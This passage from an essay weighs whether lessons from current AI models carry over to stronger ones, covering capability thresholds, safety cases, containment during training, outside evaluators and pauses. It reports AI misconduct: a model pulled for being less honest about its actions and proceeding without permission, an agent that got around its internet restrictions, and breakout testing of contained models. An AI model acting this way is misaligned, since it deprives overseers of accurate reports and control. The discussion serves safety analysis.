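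A category can make gradual change look sudden, since a model just below the line may be nearly identical to one just above it. OpenAI also applied the High label as a precaution, so the seven months separate two decisions about how to treat models, not two precise measurements. Still, the work did change, because the precautions OpenAI had used for earlier models were not good enough for Astra. In August, the company said that many training and testing jobs involving Astra would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

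None of these measures shows how well a model behaves, and behavior can get worse even when the step is small. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Developers can't assume that a model will behave as well as its predecessor just because it has similar abilities. However, OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, as supporters of small steps would hope.

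Future jumps in AI capability may also be larger than past ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go gives unusually clear feedback, so the example shows that such jumps are possible, but not that they are likely.

AI systems that improve themselves are a more immediate concern. Lockwood quotes passages from January 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities but also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. OpenAI said in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening but could outpace human supervision without safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. If AI did improve itself, staff might have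 no time to learn from one system before the next arrived, even if each differed only slightly from the last.

### Safety cases, outside evaluators and a slower pace

By December 2026 the leading developers no longer proposed to rely only on what they learn from releases. One addition is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for much longer.

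OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, to training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes them hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. This partly concedes Yudkowsky's point, because earlier experience would not cover behaviour that is new at each level.

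But a safety case needs evidence, and most of it has to come from systems that already exist. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. That makes sense only if results from small runs are evidence about large ones. In a safety case, the developer gives a written reason for believing they are, which a reviewer can challenge. If a monitor caught nearly all of one model's misconduct, for example, the developer should have to explain why it would catch the next model's misconduct.

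Developers can also argue that a model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment, so it depends heavily on containment during training. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is useful practice at containing its current models. But Carlsmith points out that trusting a claim about what an AI can't do is also a critical try if a mistake would be fatal.

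Amodei proposed different measures in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to using such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The evaluators could notice problems that staff have learned to ignore. Those who worked at several companies could also learn from more accidents than any one company has had, although surgeons' records suggest that some of what they learned at one company would be less useful at the next.

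A slower pace likewise makes the most sense if experience carries over, because it gives staff more time with each system before they face a stronger one. That time helps little if nothing they learn will apply, though researchers could still use it to develop a better theory. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect too little to carry over, want the world to back away from building superintelligence altogether.

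So far the pauses have been short. After an agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Epoch's capabilities index would normally rise by less than half a point in that time. A pause of that length may be enough to repair a known fault, but it doesn't give staff much more experience with current models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

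OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. In effect, the limits would be an attempt to keep each step small enough for near transfer. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or how a model would pass.

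OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. But perplexity could improve smoothly while a model gained the ability to do irreversible harm, so developers would still have to work out which level is dangerous before any model reached it.
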